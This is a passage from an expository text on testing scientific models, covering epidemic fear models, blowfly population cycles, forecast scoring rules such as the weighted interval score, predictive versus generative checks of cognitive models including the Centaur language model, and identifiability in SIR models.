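The fear model shows why it matters where a limit comes from. With the ten-day infectious period that Pant and colleagues assumed, deaths in their model can't halve faster than about every seven days, however frightened people become, because those already infected take time to recover or die. Deaths that halved every five days would contradict both this model and the constant-contact model, since the limit comes from the infectious period. The fear mechanism has a separate limit. If transmission depends only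 on today's deaths, it has to be the same on two days with the same toll, one on the way up and one on the way down. An epidemic in which people stayed at home through the whole decline would break that rule, but the slow decline by itself doesn't test it.

The data also have to be precise enough to rule out some models. In a small state that records five deaths a day at its peak, random variation could make the measured decline ratio 1 or 4 whatever the true shape of the wave, so nearly any model would be consistent with the data.

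Roberts and Pashler knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. The psychologists Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's work. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that the three from outside psychology were good practice, because it was clear how each theory limited the possible results, so the data could have contradicted it. Their objection therefore applies to fits that were very unlikely to fail, and a close fit still supports a theory when there was a real chance that the data would contradict it.

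### Patterns chosen after the fact, and matches by eye

A modeler who looks through many features of the data and reports one that the simulation matches has hardly tested the proposed mechanism. Suppose a rival model has a 60% chance of reproducing each of ten independent features. It then has a 99.99% chance of reproducing at least one. A match found this way is almost as likely if the rival is correct as if the proposed mechanism is, so it hardly changes the odds between them.

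The slow decline is partly open to this objection, since researchers wanted an explanation for it before they tested fear. The match is still worth as much as a prediction made in advance if the formula and parameter ranges would have been the same without knowledge of the curve. In practice, though, a modeler who knows the answer can try one response formula after another, keep the one that gives a slow decline and forget the rest. Modelers can prevent some of this by fixing the test quantity before the runs, or by choosing it with half of the locations and running the test on the other half.

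Judging by eye leaves even more room for choice. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024), in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, write that when nobody can compute a model's likelihood, researchers often fall back on showing that its curves look like the human curves for some parameter settings. With the right settings, a flexible model will resemble many different human curves. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, point out that many common plots rely on assumptions about the data and can mislead when those assumptions don't hold. Simulations can also resemble the recorded data even when the model fits the data badly, as with some of the cholera models for Haiti.

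### Two explanations for the same blowfly cycles

Ecologists have long used the period of a population cycle, the time from one peak to the next, to judge explanations for it. Kendall, Briggs and colleagues (1999), in *Why do populations cycle?*, tested how well this works on a population whose cycles had a known cause. In the 1950s, the entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept sheep blowflies in a laboratory, giving the larvae unlimited food and the adults a fixed ration of the protein they need to lay eggs. Adult numbers rose and fell about every 40 days because crowded adults laid fewer eggs each. Kendall and colleagues set this knowledge aside and tried to recover the cause from the counts of adults and general facts about the flies' life cycle.

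The 40-day period alone ruled out explanations in which crowding acts at once, for example by killing larvae when they are numerous. Crowding of that kind produces cycles shorter than twice the time a larva takes to develop. Blowflies develop in 12 to 16 days, so the cycles would last less than 32 days. If crowding acts after a delay, the period lies between two and four development times, which is consistent with 40 days.

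Kendall and colleagues then built two models with a delay. In the adult-competition model, crowded adults get too little protein and lay fewer eggs. In the larval-competition model, crowded larvae get too little food and grow into small adults that lay fewer eggs. They fitted both models to the counts, simulated 100 series from each, and compared 12 features of the simulations, which they call probes, with the same features of the real series. The table gives five of these probes for one fitting method, with the range containing 90% of the simulations in brackets.

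| Feature | Real flies | Adult competition | Larval competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle period (days) | 40 | 39 (36–40) | 37 (36–40) |
| Lower quartile of adult numbers | 762 | 860 (620–1,090) | 1,600 (1,360–1,830) |
| Variability of the logarithm of numbers | 0.49 | 0.63 (0.57–0.68) | 0.49 (0.43–0.54) |
| Correlation between successive counts | 0.87 | 0.67 (0.60–0.72) | 0.47 (0.37–0.56) |
| Mean cycle amplitude | 2,530 | 2,320 (2,120–2,490) | 1,610 (1,320–1,850) |

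Both models reproduce the period, so a modeler who tried only the larval model and checked only the period would have accepted the wrong cause. Both also reproduce the link between crowded adults and low egg-laying seen in real flies, although in the larval model this link is a side effect and doesn't drive the cycle. Many processes can lead to one pattern, which Kendall and colleagues call the "many-to-one" problem.

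The other features don't all favor the same model. The larval model reproduces the variability, the adult model reproduces the lower quartile, and neither reproduces the correlation between successive counts. Kendall and colleagues counted each model's successes. The models tied on the features that at least one of them matched, but the adult model did better across all 12 because it usually came closer when both missed. Counting treats related features as separate evidence, so they also used principal component analysis, which combines correlated measurements into a few uncorrelated ones. In this analysis, the real fly data fell at the edge of the adult model's simulations. With a second fitting method, the data fell outside both models' simulations but much nearer to the adult model's.

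Kendall and colleagues fitted the models to the same series they used for the comparison, and they admit that this looks circular. They answer that fitting usually targets very short or very long time scales, whereas features such as the period lie in between, and that a model's structure may prevent it from matching both the period and the amplitude. They describe the comparison as a second round of selection rather than a test, and say that the resulting model is plausible but not necessarily true.

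Encouragingly, the method found the right cause, but only for one population in a constant environment with a single limiting factor, and the true cause was among the candidates. Causes are harder to identify in field populations. Decades of study had not explained the population cycles of the pine looper, a forest moth. In 1999, Kendall and colleagues reported that they could reject some plausible causes, such as changes in the quality of the trees as food, but would probably not find a single best one. Kendall and six of the same colleagues later evaluated three of the proposed causes in *Population cycles in the pine looper moth*.

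### Several patterns at different scales

An agent-based model simulates individual trees, animals or people that follow rules, and the behavior of the whole system emerges from what they do. It may contain dozens of rules, and many combinations of them can give the same total population. In *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*, Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) set out a general strategy for designing, testing and analyzing these models. The modeler collects several patterns from the real system, at different scales, and requires one version of the model to reproduce all of them.

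Several patterns that are each weak evidence for a mechanism can be stronger evidence together. For an epidemic, a modeler might require a slow decline in a state's deaths, waves that peak at different times in different counties, and households that go out less as deaths rise nearby. If the mechanism produces each pattern 90% of the time and a rival produces each 60% of the time, each match multiplies the odds in the mechanism's favor by 1.5, and all three multiply them by about 3.4. This assumes the patterns are independent under each model. If every run of either model that produces the slow decline also produces the other two patterns, the second and third matches add no evidence.

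Patterns at different scales help because they are less likely to restate one another. A state's peak height, total deaths and decline ratio all come from one curve, and a flexible transmission rate can match all three without modeling individuals. That rate does not predict which households stay at home.

### Navarro and Evans on patterns and scores

Psychologists disagree over whether a few chosen patterns should outweigh a measure of fit to all the data. *Between the devil and the deep blue sea* (Navarro, 2019) gives an example from research on how people generalize from a small sample when they know how it was selected. A model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.91 to 0.95 in three experiments, but the curves for the separate conditions showed an effect that the model couldn't reproduce.

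In that work, Navarro and colleagues listed the ordinal patterns in the data, meaning which conditions give higher answers than others but not by how much, and largely ignored the overall fit. They showed that the model predicted the same ordering under most of its parameter values. This is a stronger result than finding one setting that works, because it shows that the pattern comes from the model's structure, not the fitting.

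Navarro's main objection to scores is that the choice between models often depends on ancillary assumptions, the details a researcher must add to make a theory computable. In one of Navarro's artificial examples, a law states that an event always happens, and a rival model treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If 1,000 trials include a single failure, perhaps a recording error, the data have a probability of exactly zero under the law and $1/(1000\times1001)$, about one in a million, under the rival, so the Bayes factor favors the rival infinitely strongly. Most scientists would still say that the law is nearly right and only lacks an allowance for error. Navarro concedes that the example is contrived and proves little about Bayes factors in real research.

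Evans (2020), in *What factors are most important in finding the best model*, replies that all the available data should count, and that selected patterns can point to the wrong model. In one of Evans's experiments, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving while the strength of the motion changed. The diffusion model holds that people add up evidence until they have enough, while the urgency-gating model holds that they rely mostly on recent evidence and become readier to answer as time passes. Average response times, and the way accuracy changed with response time, slightly favored urgency gating. But the complete distributions of choices and response times clearly favored the diffusion model. Most earlier studies of these models had looked only at the averages and the accuracy trends.

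Evans also rejects the division between core and ancillary assumptions, because a researcher who can call any failed assumption ancillary can rescue any theory. For example, mathematical work has shown that the diffusion model can fit any set of choices and response times if researchers may freely choose how the rate of accumulation varies from trial to trial. With the usual bell-shaped variation, the model is quite constrained. Evans proposes treating each version as a separate model and comparing them all.

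Evans's solution is better for testing a proposed cause when a modeler can carry it out. A Bayes factor multiplies the odds as in the calculation for a matched pattern, but it is computed from the complete dataset instead of the pattern. A model can therefore score better because of a detail that has nothing to do with the cause. For example, a constant-contact model that allows for low reporting at weekends might beat a fear model that doesn't, only because of the weekend term. Giving both models the same weekend term removes the problem, but the modeler has to notice it first. Checking which patterns each model misses is a good way to do that, and Evans agrees that such checks help to find out what went wrong.

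In Navarro's method, whether a pattern appears under "most" parameter values depends on the range of values the researcher chooses, just as the Bayes factor for New York depended on how strong a response to deaths Pant and colleagues allowed.

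## What a forecast score rewards

Like a Bayes factor, a forecast score is based on all the observations instead of a few chosen patterns. The forecaster also commits to probabilities before the observations exist and so can't adjust the model to match them. A good score is therefore harder to get by accident than a close fit, but it measures only how well a model predicts recorded numbers.

### Scoring an interval

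Epidemic forecasters usually report their uncertainty as intervals. A 90% prediction interval runs from a lower limit $l$ to an upper limit $u$, and leaves a 5% chance that the observation $y$ falls below it and a 5% chance that it falls above. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to grade such a forecast with the interval score:

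$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability left outside the interval, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the observation falls outside it. The penalty grows with the size of the miss, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% interval of 80 to 120 deaths for next week, and the state records 130. The interval is 40 wide, and the observation is 10 above its upper limit. Each death beyond the limit adds $2/0.1=20$ points, so the score is $40+200=240$. A wider interval of 60 to 140 would get a better (lower) score of 80. If the state had recorded 110 deaths, the narrower interval would have scored better, with 40 against 80.

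With the factor $2/\alpha$, forecasters do best on average by reporting the limits they believe in. Raising the upper limit by one death adds one point to the score every week for the extra width, and removes 20 points in each week when the observation is above the new limit. This improves the average score if the chance of a higher observation is more than 1 in 20. The best upper limit is therefore the number that the forecaster thinks has a 5% chance of being too low.

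The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median forecast $m$:

$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

$K$ is the number of intervals. The weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the factor $2/\alpha_k$ in the penalties, so an observation 10 deaths outside an interval adds a penalty of 10 to the sum. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the WIS is the distance between that number and the observation.

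The table scores two invented forecasts, each with a median of 100 and two intervals, against two possible outcomes.

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | 90–110 | 80–120 |
| 90% interval | 80–120 | 60–140 |
| WIS if 105 people die | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| WIS if 130 people die | 20.8 | 15.6 |

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the United States from April 2020, asked each team for a median and 11 prediction intervals, from 10% to 98%. With many evenly spaced intervals, the weighted interval score (WIS) comes close to the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the complete forecast distribution with the observation.

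A modeler can also split the WIS into the average interval width, the penalties for forecasting too low and the penalties for forecasting too high. Bracher and colleagues did this for two statistical models of the 2016–17 US flu season. The models' intervals were about equally wide, but the average WIS was 0.25 percentage points for the first model and 0.35 for the second, because more observations fell outside the second model's intervals. A better score does not mean that a model's probabilities are right. The first model was still badly calibrated, since its 80% intervals contained every observation.

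### Proper scores

A score is proper if forecasters get the best average result by reporting what they believe. Formally, if the data come from a distribution $F$, no other forecast has a better expected score than $F$ (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023, *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*). The score is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The WIS and the logarithmic score are both proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed outcome.

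Until the 2018–19 season, the flu forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a variation on the logarithmic score that was not proper. It gave forecasters credit for the probability they had assigned to outcomes near the observed one, as well as to the observed one. For example, a forecaster might think that flu activity will be at level 2 or level 4, with equal probability, and certainly not at level 3. If the score counts neighboring levels, an honest forecast gets credit for a probability of 50% whichever level occurs, while a forecast of 100% for level 3, which the forecaster is sure is wrong, gets credit for 100%.

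An improper score can still help with diagnosis. Moore, Rosato and Maskell (2022), in *Refining Epidemiological Forecasts with Simple Scoring Rules*, defend the normalized squared error, which divides the forecast's error by its stated standard deviation and squares the result. It would be useless as a competition score, because anyone could get close to zero by stating enormous uncertainty. But its average should be near 1 when the stated uncertainty is right, above 1 when a model is overconfident and below 1 when it is too cautious. Many proper scores combine these two faults in a single number, which doesn't show which one a model has.

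Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who reports the right distribution gets the best expected score. The forecaster with the best score may still have the wrong distribution, because usually none of the competing forecasters has the right one.

### Beating a baseline

A WIS of 30 deaths may be excellent for California in a winter wave but terrible for Vermont in June. Evaluators therefore compare models with a baseline that forecasts the same quantities. The Forecast Hub's baseline uses the latest week's reported deaths as its median and bases its intervals on past week-to-week changes.

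Teams also forecast different weeks and places, and a team that joined after the winter peak would have avoided the hardest weeks. To adjust for this, evaluators compare models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both made. If $r_{ij}$ is model $i$'s average WIS divided by model $j$'s on those shared forecasts, then

$$\theta_i=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}\Big)^{1/M},\qquad \text{relative WIS}_i=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

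A relative WIS of 0.8 means about 20% less error than the baseline after the adjustment. Bosse and colleagues note that dividing average scores this way makes the result technically improper, but that most evaluators consider this harmless.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) used this method on 28 models that had submitted forecasts of weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Eighteen did better than the baseline. The table shows six of the 28 models, with the share of observations that fell inside each model's 95% intervals.

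| Model | Relative WIS | Inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 52% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

The best forecast came from the ensemble, which for most of the period took the median of all the submitted forecasts at each probability level. It had no transmission model of its own. Some of the best individual models had mechanistic parts, and others were mostly statistical. One of the better ones, USC-SI_kJalpha, was so overconfident that nearly half of the observations fell outside its 95% intervals.

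These results don't show which model features helped. Cramer and colleagues say that the Hub did not collect experiments in which a team ran the same model with and without a feature. Comparing the models that used data on people's movements with those that didn't, for example, would also pick up every other difference between the teams. Pant and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the response to deaths, but they compared fits, not forecasts.

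The choice of baseline also affects the result. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, uses ARIMA, a standard time-series model, as its baseline instead of the latest value. *Mind the Baseline* tested ten kinds of baseline on COVID-19 and influenza forecasts and found that the choice greatly affected the evaluation. A model with an average WIS of 50 looks good next to a baseline that scores 70 by repeating last week's number, but poor next to one that scores 45 by continuing the recent trend.

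### Horizon, scale and metric

The ranking of models can change with how far ahead they forecast. In the evaluation by Cramer and colleagues, 11 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. Last week's deaths are a good guide to next week's, so a baseline that repeats them is hard to beat one week ahead. Over four weeks, the epidemic has more time to turn, so a model with useful information about growth has more opportunity to beat the baseline. A smaller share of the deaths also comes from infections that occurred before the forecast was made. A good one-week score may therefore mainly reflect good handling of recent data, even if the model's account of transmission is wrong.

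Rankings also depend on the scale used for scoring. Suppose a city has 100 cases this week and cases double every week, reaching 400 in two weeks. One model assumes cases grow by a factor of 1.5 each week and forecasts 225. Another assumes a factor of 2.67 and forecasts 711. Both get weekly growth wrong by the same proportion, but their errors are 175 and 311 cases, so the model that underestimates growth scores better on counts. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors are equal. Bosse and colleagues show that the error on this scale is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed, and argue that forecasters should report logarithmic scores alongside the usual ones.

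Bracher and colleagues defend scoring forecasts on the scale of counts. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 people die should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 die, whereas a relative measure treats the two errors alike. This is a good argument when a hospital is planning beds. But a modeler who wants to know which model has the better account of transmission has less reason to let a few large outbreaks dominate the average.

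Bosse and colleagues scored seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on both the scale of counts and the logarithmic scale. For single forecasts, the models mostly ranked in the same order on both scales. When scores were averaged over many dates and countries, the models' relative scores differed considerably between the scales, and the differences were larger at longer horizons. On the scale of counts, models' scores suffered most when they forecast a continued rise after the peak. On the logarithmic scale, scores suffered more when models missed the start of a new wave while numbers were low. The Hub's ensemble scored best on both scales.

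Two proper scores can rank the same pair of forecasts differently, even on a single observation. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27, and the observed value is 190, far above both means. F gets the better logarithmic score, because its wider spread makes 190 about 1.4 times as probable as it is under G. G gets the better weighted interval score (WIS), because most of its distribution lies closer to 190. Its WIS is 88.9, against 105.3 for F, according to the paper's 2022 *Correction*, and lower is better.

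If the numbers were hospital beds, G would have been more useful, since its pessimistic scenario called for 128 beds and F's for 118. Bracher and colleagues cite the statistician Robert Winkler's argument that scores that ignore distance, like the logarithmic score, can be better for inference, while scores that account for distance make sense for many decisions. A modeler comparing explanations is doing inference, and the logarithmic score leads directly to the likelihoods in a Bayes factor. The WIS was designed for a different purpose. Later work has also found that the ranking of some epidemic models depends on the metric.

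### Small differences

In the Forecast Hub's results, UMass-MechBayes had a relative WIS of 0.63 and Karlen-pypm had 0.64. A statistician can use the Diebold–Mariano test to judge whether such a gap reflects more than luck. The test takes the difference between two models' scores for each forecast and compares the average difference with its standard error, allowing for correlation between successive differences.

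In a hypothetical comparison over 50 weeks, one model's average WIS is 29 and the other's is 30, and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 7. If the weeks were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be $7/\sqrt{50}$, or about 1, and chance alone would often produce a gap of 1. The standard error is larger in practice because a model that misses a turn in the epidemic is usually wrong for several weeks. If each week's difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, the 50 weeks contain about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the standard error is about 1.7.

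Forecasting 50 states instead of one adds less information than the number of states suggests, because a new variant can make a model wrong in all of them at once. According to Bracher and colleagues, the Diebold–Mariano test has no widely accepted extension for forecasts that are dependent across places, and forecasts for several horizons raise similar problems. Cramer and colleagues also report that correlated errors make rigorous comparisons difficult. They found that different models did best in different phases of the pandemic, and that every model had some forecasts on which it beat all the others. A model's lead over 79 weeks in one country may therefore come from a few periods that suited it.

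### Scores grade only what people record

A forecast score depends only on the forecast's probabilities and the recorded number. If a fear model and a flexible transmission curve give the same probabilities for next week's deaths, they get the same score, even if one implies that 5% of the population has caught the virus and the other implies 30%. Scoring more forecasts on which the two models give the same probabilities would not distinguish them.

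The recorded numbers also contain errors. Cramer and colleagues scored every forecast against deaths compiled by Johns Hopkins University. Some states reported weeks of old deaths at once, and in 11 cases a state's revisions made the weekly total negative, so the team left those weeks out. Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the observations in their European data because of anomalies.

Suppose 500 people die in Christmas week and 500 in the week after, but registry offices report 300 deaths and then 700. A model that predicts the true number exactly is off by 200 in both weeks. A statistical model that has learned the holiday reporting pattern may get close to both totals and score better without modeling transmission. Similarly, a term for weekend reporting can determine which model a Bayes factor favors.

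Modelers also use forecast scores to set parameters. Moore and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to data from England under seven settings of a parameter that controls how smoothly transmission may change, and used the scores to tune it. The setting that forecasts best is a sensible choice for forecasting, but it does not measure how abruptly people changed their behavior.

### Predicting the next choice and running alone

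Most scores measure how well a model forecasts when it receives fresh data before each forecast, so the model doesn't have to produce the pattern by itself. In *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) show that a model can therefore predict well but generate the pattern poorly. They compare such a model to a weather model that says tomorrow will be like today. The weather model predicts better than chance, but it can't simulate the weather without new data each day. The Forecast Hub's baseline works the same way.

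Their demonstration uses a learning task with two symbols. One symbol gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 15 trials the two probabilities swap without warning. They simulated participants who learn the value of each symbol by trial and error, moving their estimate a tenth of the way towards each outcome, with some random noise in the values. They then fitted two simple models, each with one adjustable number, to the simulated choices. The repetition model repeats its last choice with a fixed probability and ignores rewards. The win-stay, lose-switch model tends to repeat a rewarded choice and abandon an unrewarded one.

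The repetition model had the higher likelihood. As an invented example of how that can happen, suppose a participant gets a reward on 70% of trials, and repeats 90% of rewarded choices and 73% of unrewarded ones. The participant repeats about 85% of all choices but follows the win-stay, lose-switch rule on only 71% of trials, because people often stick with a good option after one bad outcome. Over 30 trials, the best-fitting repetition model makes the choices about 200 times as probable as the best-fitting win-stay, lose-switch model does.

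When the models run on their own, the repetition model switches about once every seven trials regardless of reward. Averaged over many runs, it therefore chooses the better symbol 50% of the time, both before and after the swap. The win-stay, lose-switch model chooses the better symbol about 63% of the time and moves to the other symbol soon after the swap. In the simulations by Palminteri and colleagues, the repetition model also failed completely to follow the reversal.

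The repetition model predicted well because it was given the participant's last choice on every trial. That choice already reflected what the participant had learned about the rewards, so the participant's learning raised the model's score even though the model itself couldn't learn. Forecasts of deaths that start from last week's total can benefit in the same way, since that total already reflects any change in people's behavior.

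Wilson and Collins agree that a modeler should discard the repetition model, but they treat its higher score as a warning that the win-stay, lose-switch model is missing something important. That model uses only the previous trial, while the simulated participants accumulated information over many.

Wilson and Collins also describe a case in which the wrong model does too well when run on its own. They simulated a learner that ignores which of three pictures is on the screen and learns only how often each of three buttons is rewarded. They then fitted a model that learns the right button for each picture. The model gave this learner's choices a higher probability per trial than it gave the choices of simulated learners that used the pictures, because the choices of the learner that ignored them were less random. But when run on its own with the fitted parameter values, the model learned the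 task much better than the learner that ignored the pictures.

### When the higher score reveals something real

Palminteri and colleagues also ran a comparison in which the higher-scoring model had captured a real pattern in the choices. This time they fitted the same simulated choices with a standard learning model and a response-history model, which bases each choice on a weighted average of recent choices. Only the learning model closely matched the average choices both before and after the swap, but the response-history model had the higher likelihood.

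This happened because noise in the simulated participants' values made successive choices depend on each other more than the rewards alone would explain. The standard learning model had no such noise and did not capture this dependence, while the response-history model could.

A modeler who looked only at the average choice curve would have kept the standard learning model without noticing that it lacked noise. One who looked only at the likelihood would have concluded that the participants didn't learn from rewards. The participants were noisy learners, which neither model described. This supports Evans's view that all the data should count, and Navarro's view that a modeler should look at which patterns a winning model misses.

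### Two published cases

Palminteri and colleagues recount two published studies. In the first, people saw a sequence of 2 to 16 tilted patterns and judged which of two categories it came from. The researchers wanted to know why people's answers vary even when the evidence is the same. In one model, people combine the evidence perfectly but sometimes make errors when they choose an answer. In the other, they make small errors each time they add a piece of evidence. Each model had one number for the size of the errors, and the second model predicted the choices better.

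Simulations showed where the advantage came from. If errors occur only when people choose, the variability of their answers should not depend on the length of the sequence. Errors in combining the evidence add up, so variability should increase steadily with length, as it did in people.

The other study tested whether people learn the value of an option on an absolute scale or relative to its context. Participants chose between symbols that could win them money, and separately between symbols that could lose them money. If people use an absolute scale, their later ratings should rise with each symbol's average payout. If they use a relative scale, avoiding a loss can feel like a success, so a symbol that usually avoids a loss can seem better than one that occasionally wins. The relative model predicted the choices better despite its extra parameter. When the researchers simulated both models,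 only the relative one reproduced participants' distorted ratings.

Palminteri and colleagues write that only the rejection of the losing model is definitive in such cases, since a later experiment may find an effect that the winner can't produce. But even the rejection isn't always definitive, because some other assumption may be at fault, as in the fear model in which people remember all past deaths. The rejection is convincing in the first study because the idea that errors arise only at the moment of choice implies constant variability, whatever the parameter values.

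### The survey and the guideline

Palminteri and colleagues checked how often researchers run such simulations by reviewing about 300 studies of learning and decision-making in prominent journals since 2009. Most used computational models, and more than half of those ranked models by relative criteria such as a likelihood with a penalty for extra parameters. Fewer than 20% of the remaining studies simulated the models, and they put the share without simulations at up to 82%. They say this has led a sizable fraction of studies to accept or reject theories wrongly, but the survey doesn't establish that, because they did not rerun the studies to see whether the conclusions would change. The papers also came from their own database.

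They recommend six steps:

1. Design a task that should reveal at least one effect on which the rival models disagree.
2. Before collecting data, simulate the models over wide ranges of parameters to confirm that they behave differently, and check by model recovery that the comparison picks the model that generated the data.
3. Run the experiment.
4. Confirm that the effect is present in the data.
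5. Fit the models and compare them, preferably by how well they predict data left out of the fit.
6. Simulate the fitted models and check that the winner produces the effect and, ideally, that its rivals do not.

When the data come first, only the last three steps apply. Epidemiologists are usually in that position because they can't design an epidemic wave to separate the effects of fear from those of closure orders. They can still run the simulations in step 2 to learn whether their data could distinguish the explanations.

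Leone, Postel and colleagues (2022) applied much of this advice in *Altered predictive control during memory suppression in PTSD*. They studied 175 people, 102 of whom had been exposed to the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. Participants tried to keep memories of pictures out of mind and reported when a memory intruded. The researchers wanted to track each person's expectation of the next intrusion, and had nine models of how these expectations form. Each paired one of three learning rules with one of three kinds of experience people might learn from: all recent trials, trials with the same word, or both.

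Leone and colleagues simulated each model 100 times with 200 virtual participants to see whether reported intrusions would decline over the session as they did in people. Model recovery then worked for only one of the three learning rules. With the other two, the analysis often could not identify which kind of experience had generated the simulated data. The team therefore used the rule that could be recovered, and found that the version combining both kinds of experience explained the data best. That rule was a good choice for measurement, but poor recovery means the experiment can't distinguish the versions of a model. It is not evidence that people don't learn by one of the other two rules.

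### When a correct model drifts away

A model can be correct even if its free run departs from the recorded data. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs of the same equations no longer resemble each other. For example, suppose a population's size, as a fraction of its maximum, follows $x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t)$. If one run starts at 0.400 and another at 0.401, they are at 0.998 and 0.999 after four steps, but at 0.30 and 0.997 after ten. A modeler with the exact equation and a starting measurement that is off by 0.001 would therefore get a badly wrong forecast within ten steps. A model that always forecast the long-run average would do better at that range.

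Random variation has a similar effect even without chaos. If an outbreak starts with three cases, chance may delay its growth by weeks, so runs of a correct model will peak in different weeks and may miss the recorded curve badly. Wilson and Collins describe the same problem in experiments, where one-step prediction and free simulation can differ sharply if a participant makes a sequence of choices that the model would rarely produce. A participant who happens to win several times on the worse slot machine may stay with it for a long time, and most runs of the correct model won't do the same.

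Updating a correct model with new observations can keep it close to the real path, as the particle filter does for an epidemic. A free run has no such updates, so it should reproduce features that don't depend on the exact path, such as the period of a cycle, how variable the counts are, or how quickly people adapt after a reversal. The modeler should compare these features with the data over many runs, as in a posterior predictive check. Palminteri and colleagues ask only that a model produce the effect of interest, which a correct model of a noisy system can do.

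### AI systems as simulated participants

Researchers have recently applied the distinction between predictive and generative performance to AI systems that imitate people in experiments. One such system is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues built by fine-tuning a large language model on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than models designed for the individual tasks, and its developers suggested using it to try out experiments before running them on people.

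Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested this proposal on three tasks. To measure prediction, they gave Centaur a participant's earlier choices and had it predict the next one. To measure generation, they let it respond to its own earlier choices and their outcomes.

On a reversal task like the one above, with 100 trials and a swap after trial 50, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, the language model it was built from. But when Centaur ran alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end, and in others it seemed to switch at random. Llama followed the swap more closely. Training a model to predict the next choice may encourage weak adaptation, because a person's last choice is a good clue to the next. The choices in this test came from a simulated learner, so the results don't directly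 show how far Centaur departs from people.

The other two tasks used human data. In one, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialized learning model, but did not show this effect when it generated choices itself. The other task was a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data. The specialized model did better on it at both prediction and generation.

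In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behavior without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that, on a task with two successive decisions, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.51, against 0.588 for a specialized learning model. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 60% to the choice a person made, and the other model about 56%, while guessing between two options gives 50%. The paper counts such accuracy as only one part of matching human performance. Another is whether a system relies on the same inferior strategies as people, and to the same degree.

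Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, used language models to repeat nine published experiments on business decisions. The models often reproduced the original effects, but the spread of their answers frequently differed from that of people's answers. Checking only for the effect would have missed this difference, whereas a forecast score such as the weighted interval score (WIS) would have penalized it.

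## Different hidden processes behind the same observed curve

The same weekly case reports can be compatible with very different numbers of true infections, so forecast scores based on the reports can't show which number is right. Statisticians study this problem as identifiability. Hamelin, Iggidr and colleagues (2020), in *Identifiability and Observability in Epidemiological Models*, call a model identifiable if any two different sets of parameter values lead to different observations at some point in time. Structural identifiability concerns noise-free data from a system that follows the model exactly, while practical identifiability concerns the short, noisy records people actually have.

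### Two towns with the same case reports

Take the SIR model and multiply $S$, $I$, $R$ and $N$ by a constant $c$. The number of new infections per day, $\beta SI/N$, becomes $c$ times as large, and so does the number of recoveries, $\gamma I$. The equations therefore still hold with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the epidemic keeps its shape and timing. If officials report a fraction $k$ of new infections, dividing $k$ by $c$ leaves the reports unchanged:

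$$k\,\beta\frac{SI}{N}=\frac{k}{c}\,\beta\,\frac{(cS)(cI)}{cN}.$$

Suppose one town has 1,000,000 people and reports 10% of its infections, while another has 200,000 people and reports 50%. In both towns $R_0$ is 2, people stay infectious for ten days on average, and nobody is immune at the start. The epidemic begins with 50 infectious people in the larger town and 10 in the smaller one. If contact rates stay constant, about 79.7% of the people in each town eventually catch the disease.

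Now suppose each town receives 100,000 doses of a perfect vaccine before the epidemic begins. The table shows both towns with and without the vaccine.

| | Larger town | Smaller town |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of infections reported | 10% | 50% |
| Reported cases, no vaccine | 79,700 | 79,700 |
| True infections, no vaccine | 797,000 | 159,000 |
| People each early case infects after vaccination | 1.8 | 1.0 |
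| True infections after vaccination | 659,000 | 1,400 |
| Reported cases after vaccination | 65,900 | 700 |

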